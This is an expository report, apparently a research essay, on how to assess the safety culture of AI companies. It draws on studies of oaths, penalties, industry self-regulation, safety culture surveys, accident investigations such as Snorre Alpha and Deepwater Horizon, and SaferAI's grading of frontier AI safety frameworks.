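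Another 89 people did the same walking exercise, and the experimenter then asked them to kill sow bugs, a kind of woodlouse, by funnelling as many as they could into a machine. They had 30 seconds, according to the Weird Things blog post *Macarena to Goose Stepping* (2012). People who had walked in step with the experimenter who gave the instruction put in about 54 per cent more bugs than a comparison group.

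The walk had given participants no reason to think that killing the bugs was right. If a company ceremony works the same way, it could make staff more willing to follow their leaders, whether the leaders want to delay a launch or hurry it. But the experiment had only about thirty people in each condition, and they obeyed a stranger for half a minute, so it can't show how years of all-staff meetings affect an engineer who would have to live with the results of obeying.

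In three experiments, Wiltermuth and Heath found in *Synchrony and Cooperation* that people who had acted in synchrony cooperated more in later group tasks. Feeling attached to the group might therefore reduce the free-rider problem, which common knowledge alone does not solve.

Dutch banks offer a much larger test of ceremony. Since 2015, the law has required every employee in the Dutch financial sector to take and sign an oath at a ceremony that their employer arranges. They swear, among other things, to "make the customer's interests central". In *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) sent 51 professional auditors, posing as ordinary customers, to 201 branches of two banks. Each auditor asked about a loan to buy an €8,000 car and mentioned having €12,000 in savings and no plans for the money. A Dutch budgeting institute recommended keeping about €3,800 in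 reserve, which left enough to buy the car without borrowing, but a loan would earn the bank fees and interest.

The researchers randomly divided the branches into three groups of 67. In the first group, customers only described their situation, and 31 advisers (46.3 per cent) recommended the loan more strongly than the savings. In the second, customers began by asking what the banker's oath was for, and 20 advisers (29.9 per cent) favoured the loan. In the third, customers complained that their own bank seemed to care more about profits than clients, and asked how this bank protected its clients' interests. In that group, 24 advisers (35.8 per cent) favoured the loan.

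All the advisers should already have sworn the oath, so the experiment measured the effect of a reminder. Measuring the effect of the oath itself would require a comparison with bankers who had never sworn it. Nearly half the advisers still favoured the bank's product when nobody mentioned the oath. Weitzel and Kirchler thought that the oath meant more to advisers than a general reminder about customers, because only the question about the oath had a statistically significant effect. But the two kinds of question differed by just four visits out of 67, so the data are weak evidence that their effects differ. The question about the oath barely changed the average strength of the advice. Its main effect was to make more advisers neutral between the loan and the savings, with the share rising from 4.5 to 17.9 per cent.

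Weitzel and Kirchler asked 130 financial professionals why the question might have worked, and their answers divided almost evenly. About 25 per cent thought that it made the adviser feel a moral obligation, 22 per cent that it served as a reminder, 20 per cent that such a customer seemed to know more about finance, and 30 per cent that advisers would expect a complaint. Feeling a moral obligation is closest to internalised caution, and expecting a complaint is closest to visible conformity. Disciplinary action was in fact rare, with between 3 and 24 rulings a year from 2016 to 2019, while about 87,000 bank employees had taken the oath.

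Before the results were known outside the project, 122 Dutch experts in regulation and policy predicted that the question about the oath would reduce loan-first advice by 26 percentage points. A sample of the Dutch working population predicted a reduction of about 7 points. The actual reduction was 16 points. People who design ceremonies such as oaths may tend to overestimate their effect. In an earlier experiment that Weitzel and Kirchler cite, mystery shoppers found no improvement in advice at a Dutch bank after its advisers had taken ethics training.

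Kingsuwankul, Tergiman and Villeval (2023), in *Why do oaths work?*, designed a laboratory experiment to separate three reasons why someone might dislike breaking an oath of honesty. The other player or an audience may think badly of them, or they may think badly of themselves. Only the last would restrain someone nobody could catch, so an AI company that wanted its engineers to be careful in private would need an oath that worked that way.

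A failed replication gives reason for caution about research on small prompts to honesty. In 2012, Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed an honesty declaration at the top instead of at the bottom. Their evidence included two laboratory experiments and a field experiment in which thousands of a car insurer's customers reported their mileage. Government agencies adopted the idea. In 2020, the same five researchers, with Ariella Kristal and Ashley Whillans, reported that the effect did not replicate in five similar experiments with 4,559 people or in a close repetition of one of the original experiments with 1,235 people.

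In 2021 the research blog Data Colada found that the insurance data showed signs of fabrication. Drivers were about as likely to have covered 40,000 miles as 10,000, and hardly anyone had rounded their mileage, though people tend to when they read it off a dashboard. The journal retracted the paper that year. In 2023 the blog also reported evidence of tampering in one of the laboratory experiments.

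The idea had been attractive because it seemed to offer a large change in conduct for almost no money, and sign-off ceremonies are attractive for the same reason. Weitzel and Kirchler registered their plan in advance and published their data, so their modest result deserves more trust. A large, independent study should replicate Wiltermuth's result before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

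### Minimum requirements and weak penalties

Rules imposed by a company may weaken the care that people would have taken without them. The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld looked for this effect in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). In their laboratory game, one player (the agent) had 120 points and decided how many to give to another (the principal), who received two points for each one given up. The principal could set a minimum or leave the agent free to choose.

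When the principal could impose a minimum of 5 points, agents gave an average of about 25 if the principal left them free and about 12 if the principal imposed it. With a minimum of 10, the averages were about 23 and 17.5. Imposing a minimum of 20 raised the average from about 17 to 25, because it forced the least generous agents to give much more. Most of the agents who reacted badly to control said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom.

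Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner (2012) repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 points four times, with 476 people, and their findings largely conflicted with the original results. Some agents did become less generous when a minimum was imposed, but usually not by enough to outweigh what the minimum gained from the others.

If an AI company requires at least two days of testing for a certain danger, engineers who would have spent a week might stop after two days, particularly if they take the rule as a sign that managers don't trust them. The repetitions make it doubtful that this loss would usually exceed the gain from engineers who would otherwise have spent an afternoon. Both sets of experiments give more reason to worry about a very low minimum than a demanding one.

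Weak penalties may reduce compliance. In *Sanctioning systems, decision frames, and cooperation*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) asked participants to imagine running a factory in a polluting industry. The manufacturers had agreed to run expensive scrubbers, which clean the gas from their smokestacks. Some participants learned that a factory that broke the agreement faced a small chance of being caught and a small fine, while others faced no penalty. In two studies, participants cooperated less under the weak penalty than under none. The second study suggested that the penalty led people to see the choice as a business decision rather than an ethical one, so they could weigh the small fine against the expense of running the scrubbers.

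*A Conceptual Review of Decision Making in Social Dilemmas*, a later paper by Weber, Kopelman and Messick, places this in a broader theory. It argues that people facing such choices ask themselves, "What does a person like me do in a situation like this?" A fine can change what kind of situation they think they are in. The theory is close to Kelman's identification, since people's answers depend on the role they have in mind. An engineer may delay a launch to repeat a doubtful test if she thinks of herself as a safety researcher, but may work out what the delay would cost if she thinks of herself as the manager of a launch budget.

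The factory scenario resembles the position of AI companies more closely than most of this research, because in both cases competitors have each promised to take an expensive precaution that mainly benefits other people. But the participants ran imaginary factories and had no colleagues to face if they broke the agreement. Penalties also don't always weaken conscience. In experiments on conservation, people felt guiltier about failing to cooperate when a formal penalty existed, and they disapproved more of others who failed to cooperate.

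### Voluntary codes in the chemical industry

In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The American chemical industry's trade association later launched Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practices that every member had to adopt. For many years the association did not expel members for ignoring the code, and no independent inspector checked whether they complied.

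Andrew King and Michael Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American factories above a certain size had to report their releases of toxic chemicals to the government whether or not they belonged to the association, so King and Lenox could compare members with other chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. They adjusted for how toxic each chemical was and how much pollution a factory of that size and type would normally produce. Members improved more slowly than non-members. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger (2013) later studied the years 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 per cent relative to similar plants outside the programme.

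King and Lenox concluded that an industry has difficulty regulating itself effectively without explicit sanctions. A firm with a poor record has a lot to gain from belonging to a respectable programme, and if nobody checks, it can enjoy the reputation without paying for improvements. Careless members then benefit from the good name of sincere ones. In Meyer and Rowan's terms, Responsible Care gave its members legitimacy while allowing some of them to decouple the code from what they did in their plants.

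In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel investigated when such commitments change conduct. They studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Some had committed to policing themselves under a government programme that reduced penalties for companies that found, reported and corrected their own violations. Facilities were more likely to keep the commitment if regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily, and if they had volunteered without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a history of breaking the rules were significantly less likely to follow through.

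Short and Toffel's findings fit the experiments on control better than they first appear to. Regular inspection of a whole industry doesn't single anyone out for distrust, and it assures an honest company that its rivals can't easily cheat. A threat aimed at one company gives it a reason to make whatever promise will end the threat. This evidence suggests that an AI company that published its framework before anyone demanded one is more likely to follow it than a company that published under pressure, provided that somebody inspects both. The weak results for those with poor compliance records give little reason to expect a new policy to reform a company that ignored its old ones.

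Researchers can measure a chemical plant's toxic releases, so King and Lenox could find out whether a code worked without knowing the motives of the people who followed it. If an AI company's staff fail to notice that a model could help a terrorist, the error may cause no harm for years, or ever. Outsiders who judge AI companies therefore have much less information about results and depend more on evidence of conduct.

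### Covert measurement at an AI company

A company's computers can record some of that conduct, including when an evaluation started, how many attempts the engineers made, how long they spent reading the results and whether they repeated a suspicious test. An investigator with access to these logs could test whether people take the same care when nobody is watching. She could compare evaluations that will appear in a public report with those that only the team will see, or the weeks when an outside evaluator is visiting with the weeks before and after. A sharp drop in repeated tests after the evaluator left would resemble the pattern at the hospital dispensers.

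Such a comparison might not require much data. *Validity of hand antisepsis adherence observations*, which used Wi-Fi-enabled dispensers, found that ten observation periods within five weeks were enough for a statistically significant result. A more serious difficulty is knowing how often people should have acted. The dispensers counted how often staff cleaned their hands, but the number of times they should have cleaned them depended on the patients, so the researchers based it on a standard patient. At an AI company, the logs would show how many concerns engineers had raised, but not how many they had noticed and kept to themselves, so a month with few reports could mean either that the model was safe or that engineers had stayed silent.

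Investigators could adapt the disguised-customer method by slipping an alarming result into a batch of routine ones and seeing whether anyone reported it. Outsiders couldn't do this without management's permission, and some researchers would object. The university ethics board that approved the Dutch bank study accepted that each adviser would lose a few minutes to a fake customer, but a false alarm about a dangerous model could take up days of work by people who have real dangers to assess. Staff would also learn to expect planted results, as nurses learned to recognise the students, and might start to treat a real alarm as a drill.

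Investigators would also have far fewer events to count. The São Paulo sensors recorded more than 26,000 occasions for hand cleaning with no observer present, while an AI company makes only a few major release decisions a year. An investigator could calculate how often engineers repeat doubtful tests, but could hardly calculate how often their leaders put safety ahead of a launch. The pressures also differ. Cleaning one's hands takes seconds, and an adviser who recommends savings loses one small loan, but an engineer who holds up a major release may anger hundreds of colleagues. She may also be much more careful than a tired nurse, because she knows the decision is important. We can't infer from the hospital figures whether the pressure or the extra care would have the larger effect.

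Covert measurement may be possible even where staff know they are constantly monitored, such as at companies that use AI models to review employees' work. The hospital dispensers counted uses all day, yet staff used them more than twice as often when a human auditor came into view. People may stop noticing a record that nobody seems to act on. Logs that managers rarely consult could therefore be a good guide to how engineers behave when they don't feel watched, until managers start using the logs to decide bonuses.

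## Safety culture surveys and accident investigations

An AI company's computer logs might show how often engineers repeat a doubtful test, but not what they think of the rule that requires it. Other dangerous industries use safety culture surveys to ask staff directly. If an accident follows, investigators question many of the same people with the company's records in front of them. Comparing the survey results with the investigation's findings is one way to find out whether staff described their workplace accurately before the accident.

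### How a survey is built and scored

In the summer of 2010, employees at 63 of the 65 nuclear power plants then operating in the United States received a safety questionnaire by email. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) describe its development in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. The first draft had 110 statements, drawn from official guidance, earlier surveys and industry experts' views. One read, "At this station, nuclear safety takes priority over production goals." Respondents rated their agreement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), or ticked "do not know".

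The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method, to group statements that employees tended to answer in related ways. For example, if people who think that managers reward the reporting of problems also tend to think that managers act on the reports, both answers probably reflect a single opinion about managers. The analysis produced nine groups, including management commitment, willingness to raise concerns, and "questioning attitude", which covers whether staff promptly notice and report dangerous conditions. The researchers found the groups using half of the responses, cut 50 statements that were confusing, repetitive or unrelated to the rest, and checked the pattern on the other half. A plant's overall score was the average of its employees' answers to the remaining 60 statements.

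A plant where everyone answers 5 has the same average as one where half the staff answer 7 and the other half answer 3, but only the first has a shared view. Morrow and colleagues therefore checked whether people at the same plant answered alike. The overall score and four of the nine clusters passed the usual threshold for a stable plant average. The survey measures agreement better than Kotter and Heskett's outside observers did, but it is a weaker guide to how intensely staff hold their views, since ticking 7 takes no more effort than ticking 4.

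The survey team picked about 100 people at random from each plant and asked senior managers to announce the survey and encourage people to take part. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48 per cent responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers, an average of 46 per plant. The views of those who didn't respond are unknown. Some were probably busy, and some may have doubted that they could safely complain in a survey their managers were promoting.

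### What staff are willing to say

The average overall score was 5.61 out of 7. Staff gave their lowest scores to management commitment, at 5.07, and their highest to their own sense of responsibility, at 6.54. Nearly everyone strongly agreed with statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns," but people can agree either because they care about danger or because they know what they are supposed to say. Morrow and colleagues suspected that people rate their own attitudes more favourably than those of their coworkers or employer. Answers about personal responsibility were unrelated to most measures of plant performance, so the questions that came closest to asking about internalised caution were also the least useful.

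Questions about fear have a different defect, which is that the fear they are meant to detect also distorts the answers. One asked respondents whether they agreed that they could admit a mistake to a supervisor without fear. An employee who is afraid of her supervisor will disagree only if she trusts that the supervisor will never see her answer. Anonymity helps if people believe in it, but on a team of five safety researchers at an AI company, a few details about job and seniority would be enough to identify anyone.

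Employees sometimes admit in surveys that they fear reprisal. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* (2017) describes numerous surveys of the American nuclear regulator's employees in which an "unacceptably high percentage" were afraid of reprisal. The Union is an advocacy group and a frequent critic of the regulator, but the answers came from the regulator's staff. A bad result like this is more informative than a good one, because staff may give favourable answers whether they are convinced or merely conforming, but few would invent a fear of reprisal to please their managers.

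Interviews can reveal what questionnaires miss. Rolfsen (2017), in *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture*, found that questionnaires and interviews at Norway's rail administration gave different results, and argued that questionnaires alone are insufficient. The administration worked hard to correct the weaknesses identified in the first assessment, but a follow-up a year later suggested that the corrective measures had organisational shortcomings similar to those they were meant to fix.

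A questionnaire may also fail to measure safety culture. *Surveys of organizational culture and safety culture in nuclear power* reports that a specialised safety culture scale used at one American nuclear plant did not distinguish between groups of employees that the researchers expected to differ.

### Scores and safety records

The best defence of surveys is that their scores correlate with things the respondents don't control. Morrow and colleagues compared each plant's 2010 survey score with eleven measures of its performance in 2010 and 2011. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect linear relationship in which plants with higher scores had fewer problems, and 0 would mean no linear relationship.

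| Measure of plant performance | Correlation with overall score, 2010 | Correlation with overall score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned emergency shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Inspection findings linked to wider weaknesses | −0.39 | −0.20 (not significant) |
| Safety allegations made to the regulator | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Regulator's level of extra oversight | −0.23 (not significant) | −0.30 |
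| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Accidents to workers | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

Thirteen of the 22 correlations with the overall score were statistically significant, all in the expected direction, but they were modest. A correlation of −0.37 means that differences in score account for about 14 per cent of the variation in emergency shutdowns between plants.

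The survey's timing weakens the 2010 figures. Employees answered in June, July and August, so staff at a plant that had already had several emergency shutdowns that year may have rated it lower because of them. The 2011 figures are less open to this objection, although a plant with old equipment could have trouble and an unhappy workforce in both years. Morrow and colleagues did not claim that safety culture caused the results.

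Plants whose staff reported a weaker questioning attitude had more allegations made to the regulator, with correlations of −0.41 in 2010 and −0.48 in 2011. This may be because employees who lack confidence in their plant's procedures take their concerns outside. Complaints to outsiders about an AI company could similarly come from staff who care about danger but have lost confidence in their managers. The number of complaints would then be a poor measure of how much staff care, though a better one of how well the company listens to them.

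Studies in other industries have found relationships of a similar size. *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of 90 studies of workers ranging from nurses to fishermen. Many had measured safety climate, or employees' perceptions of how their workplace handles safety. When researchers compared individuals, the average correlation between safety climate and accidents was only −0.14 (27 samples, 27,639 people). When they compared work groups or whole organisations, it was −0.39 (13 samples, 421 groups).

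The difference may be partly because averaging many answers removes some of the quirks of individual respondents. Christian and colleagues also argued that people are unlikely to share a perception unless something real in their surroundings produces it. On either explanation, an AI company would learn more from a team's average answer than from any one engineer's.

In the comparisons of individuals, workers themselves supplied 92 per cent of the measures of safe behaviour and accidents. Cheerful workers could therefore have rated both their workplace and their own conduct too highly, producing a correlation even if the two were unrelated. This bias can't explain the group result, because safety climate had a stronger correlation with medical and official accident records (−0.42) than with accidents that workers reported to researchers (−0.21), though the second figure comes from only two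 samples.

Official records are also incomplete. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, 2016) cites a government audit suggesting that up to two thirds of American workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because employees fear discipline or losing a bonus. If frightened workers hide their injuries but answer the survey honestly, a bad workplace will have a poor score but few reported injuries, and researchers will underestimate the value of surveys. They will overestimate it if those workers also flatter the company in the survey.

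Christian and colleagues also distinguished safety compliance, which is behaviour the employer requires, from safety participation, which is voluntary and includes helping a colleague work safely, proposing a change or blowing the whistle. Individuals' perceptions of safety climate correlated at 0.48 with compliance and 0.59 with participation. For groups, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.59. Participation is the closest measure in these studies to taking care where no rule applies, so the pattern suggests that a good climate encourages more than compliance. But the margins of error overlapped, and most of the data on participation were self-reported.

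### Sincere programmes and steady results

For *Managing Ethics and Legal Compliance* (1999), Linda Treviño, Gary Weaver, David Gibson and Barbara Toffler asked more than 10,000 employees at six large American companies what they thought their employer's ethics programme was for. Employees who believed it existed to promote shared values reported less misconduct around them and thought colleagues were readier to seek advice and to bring managers bad news. Programmes that employees saw as a way to prevent lawbreaking also did some good, but those they saw as a way to protect top managers from blame seemed to do harm.

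The written code and the telephone hotline mattered less than what employees saw in practice, such as whether leaders took ethics seriously and whether the company treated people fairly and followed through on its policies. An AI company could ask its staff what its safety framework is for. If most of them answered that it was there to protect the leadership, that would be strong evidence of decoupling. Favourable answers should be read more cautiously, because the same employees judged both the ethics programme and its results, and someone who likes their employer tends to speak well of both.

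Even an accurate finding that a company's culture is strong is less reassuring in a fast-moving industry. Jesper Sørensen used Kotter and Heskett's ratings, despite his doubts about them, in *The Strength of Corporate Culture and the Reliability of Firm Performance* (2002). He found that in stable industries, companies with strong cultures had steadier financial results than others, but that this advantage disappeared in volatile industries. His explanation was that people who agree on how to do things are good at refining what they already do, but slower to notice that conditions have changed. Sørensen studied profits and cash flow rather than accidents, but frontier AI is a highly volatile industry, and staff who agree on an existing list of dangers may be slow to notice a new one.

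### The survey and the blowout at Snorre Alpha

On 28 November 2004, workers on Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform in the North Sea, were pulling a length of steel casing out of a well. Equinor (2005), then called Statoil, later explained that the movement created suction that drew gas into the well. The gas escaped through worn casing and came up through the seabed. About 200 people worked on the platform, and the leak could have caused an explosion. Nobody was injured, but TerraDaily (2005) reported that Norway's petroleum safety regulator considered the leak one of the most serious incidents ever on the Norwegian shelf and found "serious failings and inadequacies" in how Statoil planned and carried out the drilling.

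Staff on the Snorre A platform had completed a safety culture survey the year before the blowout. Antonsen, in *Assessing safety culture*, compared its results with two investigations of the accident. The staff had described their workplace favourably, while the investigators described serious weaknesses. A third inquiry, by Statoil and university researchers, found problems that a good survey should already have revealed. According to Equinor's *Snorre A blowout causes analysed* (2005), the platform's organisation had not sufficiently welcomed professional objections and critical questions, and this had weakened its safety barriers.

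Similarly, researchers surveyed a Dutch air force helicopter squadron in September 2013, and in October one of its helicopters struck a light post with its rotor blades while taxiing. *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022) describes the survey, which the researchers hoped would do better than the one at Snorre Alpha because it did not ask people to mark a scale. For each of 28 topics, respondents read five descriptions of a workplace in random order and chose the one most like their own. The descriptions matched the five rungs of a ladder, from "pathological", where the mission matters more than safety, to "generative", the most mature. Thirty-one of the squadron's 76 members took part.

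They described a squadron that was open, balanced safety against the mission and learned from earlier accidents, but the investigators found otherwise. The co-pilot had seen the light post but didn't mention it over the intercom, because it seemed far enough away. The crew used non-standard radio calls. Three years earlier, another helicopter had hit a container while taxiing.

In one respect the crew behaved better than the survey responses suggested. About a quarter of respondents thought that crews could refuse a risky training mission but never would. On the day of the accident, the crew refused a parking spot that they considered unsafe. The marshaller who had directed them there left in irritation, so they taxied on without him, as the rules allowed. Boskeljon-Horst and colleagues classified several of the crew's decisions as signs of a highly mature culture, in which staff have the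 power to act on their own judgement. The investigators, however, blamed the accident partly on those decisions.

These two cases show that staff can describe a workplace very favourably shortly before it has a serious accident. They can't show that favourable surveys predict accidents, although the title of the Dutch paper suggests that they do. Researchers chose both workplaces because something had gone wrong there, and nobody compares surveys with investigations on platforms that never had a blowout. A good safety culture also makes accidents rarer but doesn't prevent them all. As an invented example, suppose the yearly chance of a blowout is 1 per cent on a platform with a good culture and 2 per cent on one with a bad culture. An observer who was 80 per cent confident after the survey that the culture was good should still be 67 per cent confident after a blowout, if she knows nothing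 else about it.

Investigators' findings about how the accident happened are therefore stronger evidence against the survey than the accident itself. Managers at Snorre Alpha discouraged objections before the blowout, and would have done so even if the well had held. A survey that missed this failed to find something it was designed to find. Employees whose objections are received coolly may stop making them, and eventually may not see their silence as a problem worth reporting.

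The recovery of the well also complicates any test that rewards following rules, because an auditor with a checklist would have marked down the people who carried it out. According to World Oil (2008), about 35 people stayed aboard after helicopters had evacuated most of the others. They broke several safety regulations to restore the main power, then mixed and pumped in drilling mud until the gas stopped flowing.

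### Executives aboard the Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, four senior managers flew out to the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico. Two worked for BP, which was drilling the well, and two for Transocean, which owned the rig. They came partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an accident that kept anyone off work. That evening gas came up the well and exploded, killing eleven people.

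The sociologist Andrew Hopkins studied the visit in *Management Walk-Arounds* (2011). The managers took safety seriously and spent part of the day asking about it, but their questions dealt mainly with hazards that injure individual workers, such as slips, falls and dropped objects. They asked much less about how the crew was controlling the well, although losing control of it could kill everyone aboard.

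The visitors came very close to finding out, because they toured the rig while the crew was testing whether cement had sealed the bottom of the well. The workers lowered the pressure inside and watched for it to rise again, which would suggest that oil or gas was getting in. The pressure in the drill pipe did rise, but the crew talked themselves into an explanation, tried the test on a second pipe, saw no flow and concluded that the well was sealed. The visitors entered the drilling cabin while people were still discussing the confusing readings. One of the Transocean managers suggested that two senior rig staff stay behind to help, and the tour moved on. He later asked how the test had gone and got a thumbs-up.

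Hopkins thought that the visitors should have asked for the evidence behind the result. This was harder on a congratulatory visit, because guests who have come to praise a crew will feel rude asking for proof that it has done its job. The ceremony was sincere and rewarded something real, but it drew attention towards the dangers that the company already counted. The nuclear survey also suggests that worker safety and reactor safety are distinct, because a plant's overall score was related to several measures of how safely it ran the reactor but not to how often its workers had accidents. An AI company could likewise have an excellent record of preventing data leaks and still run poor tests for whether a model can help make a biological weapon.

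*Deep Water* (2011), the report of the presidential commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster, describes a survey of the rig's crew about five weeks before the explosion. Reviewers hired by Transocean judged the rig relatively strong in many core aspects of safety management. Yet about 46 per cent of the crew members surveyed felt that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations. A manager who read only the overall verdict would have missed this reason to ask the crew what they weren't reporting, though the same figure might have been ordinary on rigs that had no explosion.

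### Documents and understanding at Boeing

After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the US Congress ordered an expert review of the company's safety culture. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, convened a panel, which reported in February 2024. Its members read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing's documents, reviewed seven surveys and conducted over 250 interviews.

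The panel found that Boeing's written safety management procedures reflected the international and American frameworks on which regulators expect companies to base them. It also found a "disconnect" between senior managers and other employees over safety culture. The procedures and training were complicated and kept changing, which confused staff, and many didn't understand their own part in the system. Some employees doubted that the company's channels for reporting problems would protect them from retaliation. Boeing had reorganised the management of the engineers who check its aircraft on the regulator's behalf, which reduced the opportunities to punish them for raising problems. But the panel thought that managers could still retaliate through pay and layoff decisions.

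The confusion doesn't clearly indicate either conviction or conformity, because an engineer can't follow a procedure she doesn't understand, whether she cares about safety or only wants to look obedient. Boeing's documents matched the official framework well, and the panel discovered the problem by asking employees what the documents meant for their own work. Outsiders could ask the same question of employees at an AI company that revises its safety framework several times in three years.

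The panel had another advantage over most investigators, because it began work in 2023 and was asked to assess the company rather than explain a particular accident. It was still aware of accidents, however. Congress had ordered the review because of two crashes, and a fuselage panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight the month before the report appeared.

### Hindsight bias

People who know how an event turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people descriptions of little-known events, including a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some read that a particular side had won, and others read nothing about the outcome. Those who had read an outcome judged it more probable, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know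 it. Knowing the outcome also changed which details in the description they considered relevant. Similarly, an investigator who knows that a well exploded will pick out the one odd pressure reading from a day of readings.

Experts can make a closely related error, judging a decision more harshly because its outcome was bad. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (1991), Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney asked 112 anaesthetists to judge the care in cases where a patient had been harmed. The researchers wrote two versions of each case, identical except that the injury was temporary in one and permanent in the other. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one reduced the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points.

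Hindsight affects how much weight to give the comparisons between surveys and investigations. Staff at Snorre Alpha answered their survey before the blowout, while the investigators knew it had happened. Some of the gap between the two accounts probably arose because the staff were too generous and the investigators too harsh. The Dutch researchers also used their own judgement to assign each of the investigators' findings to a rung of the ladder.

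Investigators can also change their minds about what caused an accident. In January 2005, Oil & Gas Journal's *Human error cited for Snorre A gas leak* (2005) reported that Statoil blamed the leak on human error. By November, Statoil was pointing to weaknesses in its organisation, management and work processes. The later account is fuller and probably better, but it came from asking different questions about the well, not from new observations of it.

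*Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015), a study of Norwegian petroleum investigations, argues that investigators who blame an accident on poor safety culture may give up too early on finding out why people acted as they did. It adds that blaming widespread rule-breaking on culture may have encouraged companies to concentrate on enforcing compliance. If so, an inquiry into whether staff really cared about danger would lead to more visible rule-following.

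Investigators can reduce the bias by relying on records that predate the accident, such as the Deepwater Horizon crew's survey answers about fear of reprisals. They can also look for the same faults where no accident happened. If managers visiting fifty other rigs also asked only about slips and falls, the questions asked on 20 April were a common failing of the industry and do little to distinguish that crew from others. An evaluator at an AI company could go further and write down, before a model's release, which actions would count as careless, so that she couldn't adjust her standard after learning whether the model did harm.

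### Surveying the staff of an AI company

Companies themselves answer the Future of Life Institute's safety questionnaire, so their answers can't replace anonymous answers from staff. A staff survey at an AI company would face all the problems above and at least one more. Employees often own shares in the company, and a damaging survey could lower the value of those shares. If employees expect managers to publish the results, even those certain of their anonymity have a financial reason to answer favourably.

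Survey questions can be worded to make flattering answers harder to give. Asking engineers whether they take safety seriously would probably produce another score as high as 6.54 out of 7. A better survey would ask about events, such as whether anyone on their team had reported a doubtful test result in the past six months, and what happened next. Managers could check some of these answers against the company's logs. Outsiders would also learn much more from the full distribution of answers, the response rate and the results for each large team than from an average, which could hide concern within the safety team if most other employees were content.

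The scores would be hard to validate. Morrow and colleagues could detect modest correlations because they had 63 plants and a regulator that counted emergency shutdowns. METR's list of companies with safety frameworks had only twelve. With twelve companies, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.58 in either direction to be statistically significant, and most of the correlations in the nuclear survey were weaker than that. There is also no agreed count of near misses at AI companies to compare with the scores. Repeating the survey at the same companies every year would avoid some of these problems, since each company could be compared with its own earlier scores.

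Norway's petroleum regulator, Havtil, already publishes a survey of offshore platform workers. In 2017, according to its *RNNP*, answers about safety culture got worse and serious injuries increased, while the indicators of major accident risk improved. The regulator sent researchers to interview the workers, and more of them expressed concern that changes made in recent years had unintentionally increased the risks. A company might instead have quoted the better figures and blamed the worse answers on low morale.

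## The published frameworks and the record of compliance

Outsiders can rarely survey an AI company's staff, but they can read its published safety framework. Some researchers grade the text of these frameworks, and others check whether companies have done what they promised. A company can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Grades for the text

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI graded the frameworks of the same twelve companies that METR had listed. SaferAI rates how AI companies manage risk. The researchers drew 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each framework on each criterion from 0 per cent, if it never mentioned the subject, to 100 per cent, if its treatment was exemplary. Firm promises earned more than hedged ones such as "we may consider".

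Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, OpenAI had 33, and the median was 18. Stelling and colleagues deliberately chose a demanding standard, since other dangerous industries have had decades to develop their methods. But they calculated that a company that matched the best existing treatment of each criterion would score 54 per cent, so a company with the median score could triple it by copying its competitors. The researchers disclosed that SaferAI had helped to write the framework of G42, which came third.

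Three of the criteria deal with culture:

- Tone from the top: the framework's language makes clear that the company is strongly committed to managing the risks of its models.
- Risk culture: the company commits to building a strong risk culture, or describes parts of one, such as risk training, safety drills or continuous updates of the framework.
- Speaking up: the company sets out clear procedures for whistleblowing and commits to a culture in which employees report non-compliance.

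Together, these criteria make up only 2.5 per cent of a company's total score. On risk culture, eight of the twelve companies scored 10 per cent or less, including OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. NVIDIA scored highest, at 75 per cent, for promising regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of danger. Anthropic received 50 per cent for compulsory information security training. xAI received the same score, partly for saying that it might survey its employees about future developments in AI.

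A low score may mean only that a company didn't document its drills. A high score may not show that staff are prepared, because drills can teach people to respond to danger but can also become a formality. Giving companies credit for continuous updates is also debatable, since Boeing's constantly changing procedures confused its staff.

### xAI's two verdicts

Stelling and colleagues gave xAI 50 per cent for tone from the top, and no company scored higher. They quoted its statement that "xAI seriously considers safety and security while developing and advancing AI models". They gave Google DeepMind 10 per cent because its framework offered little more than a remark that it was meant to complement Google's existing safety practices. xAI averaged 58 per cent across the three culture criteria, second to Anthropic.

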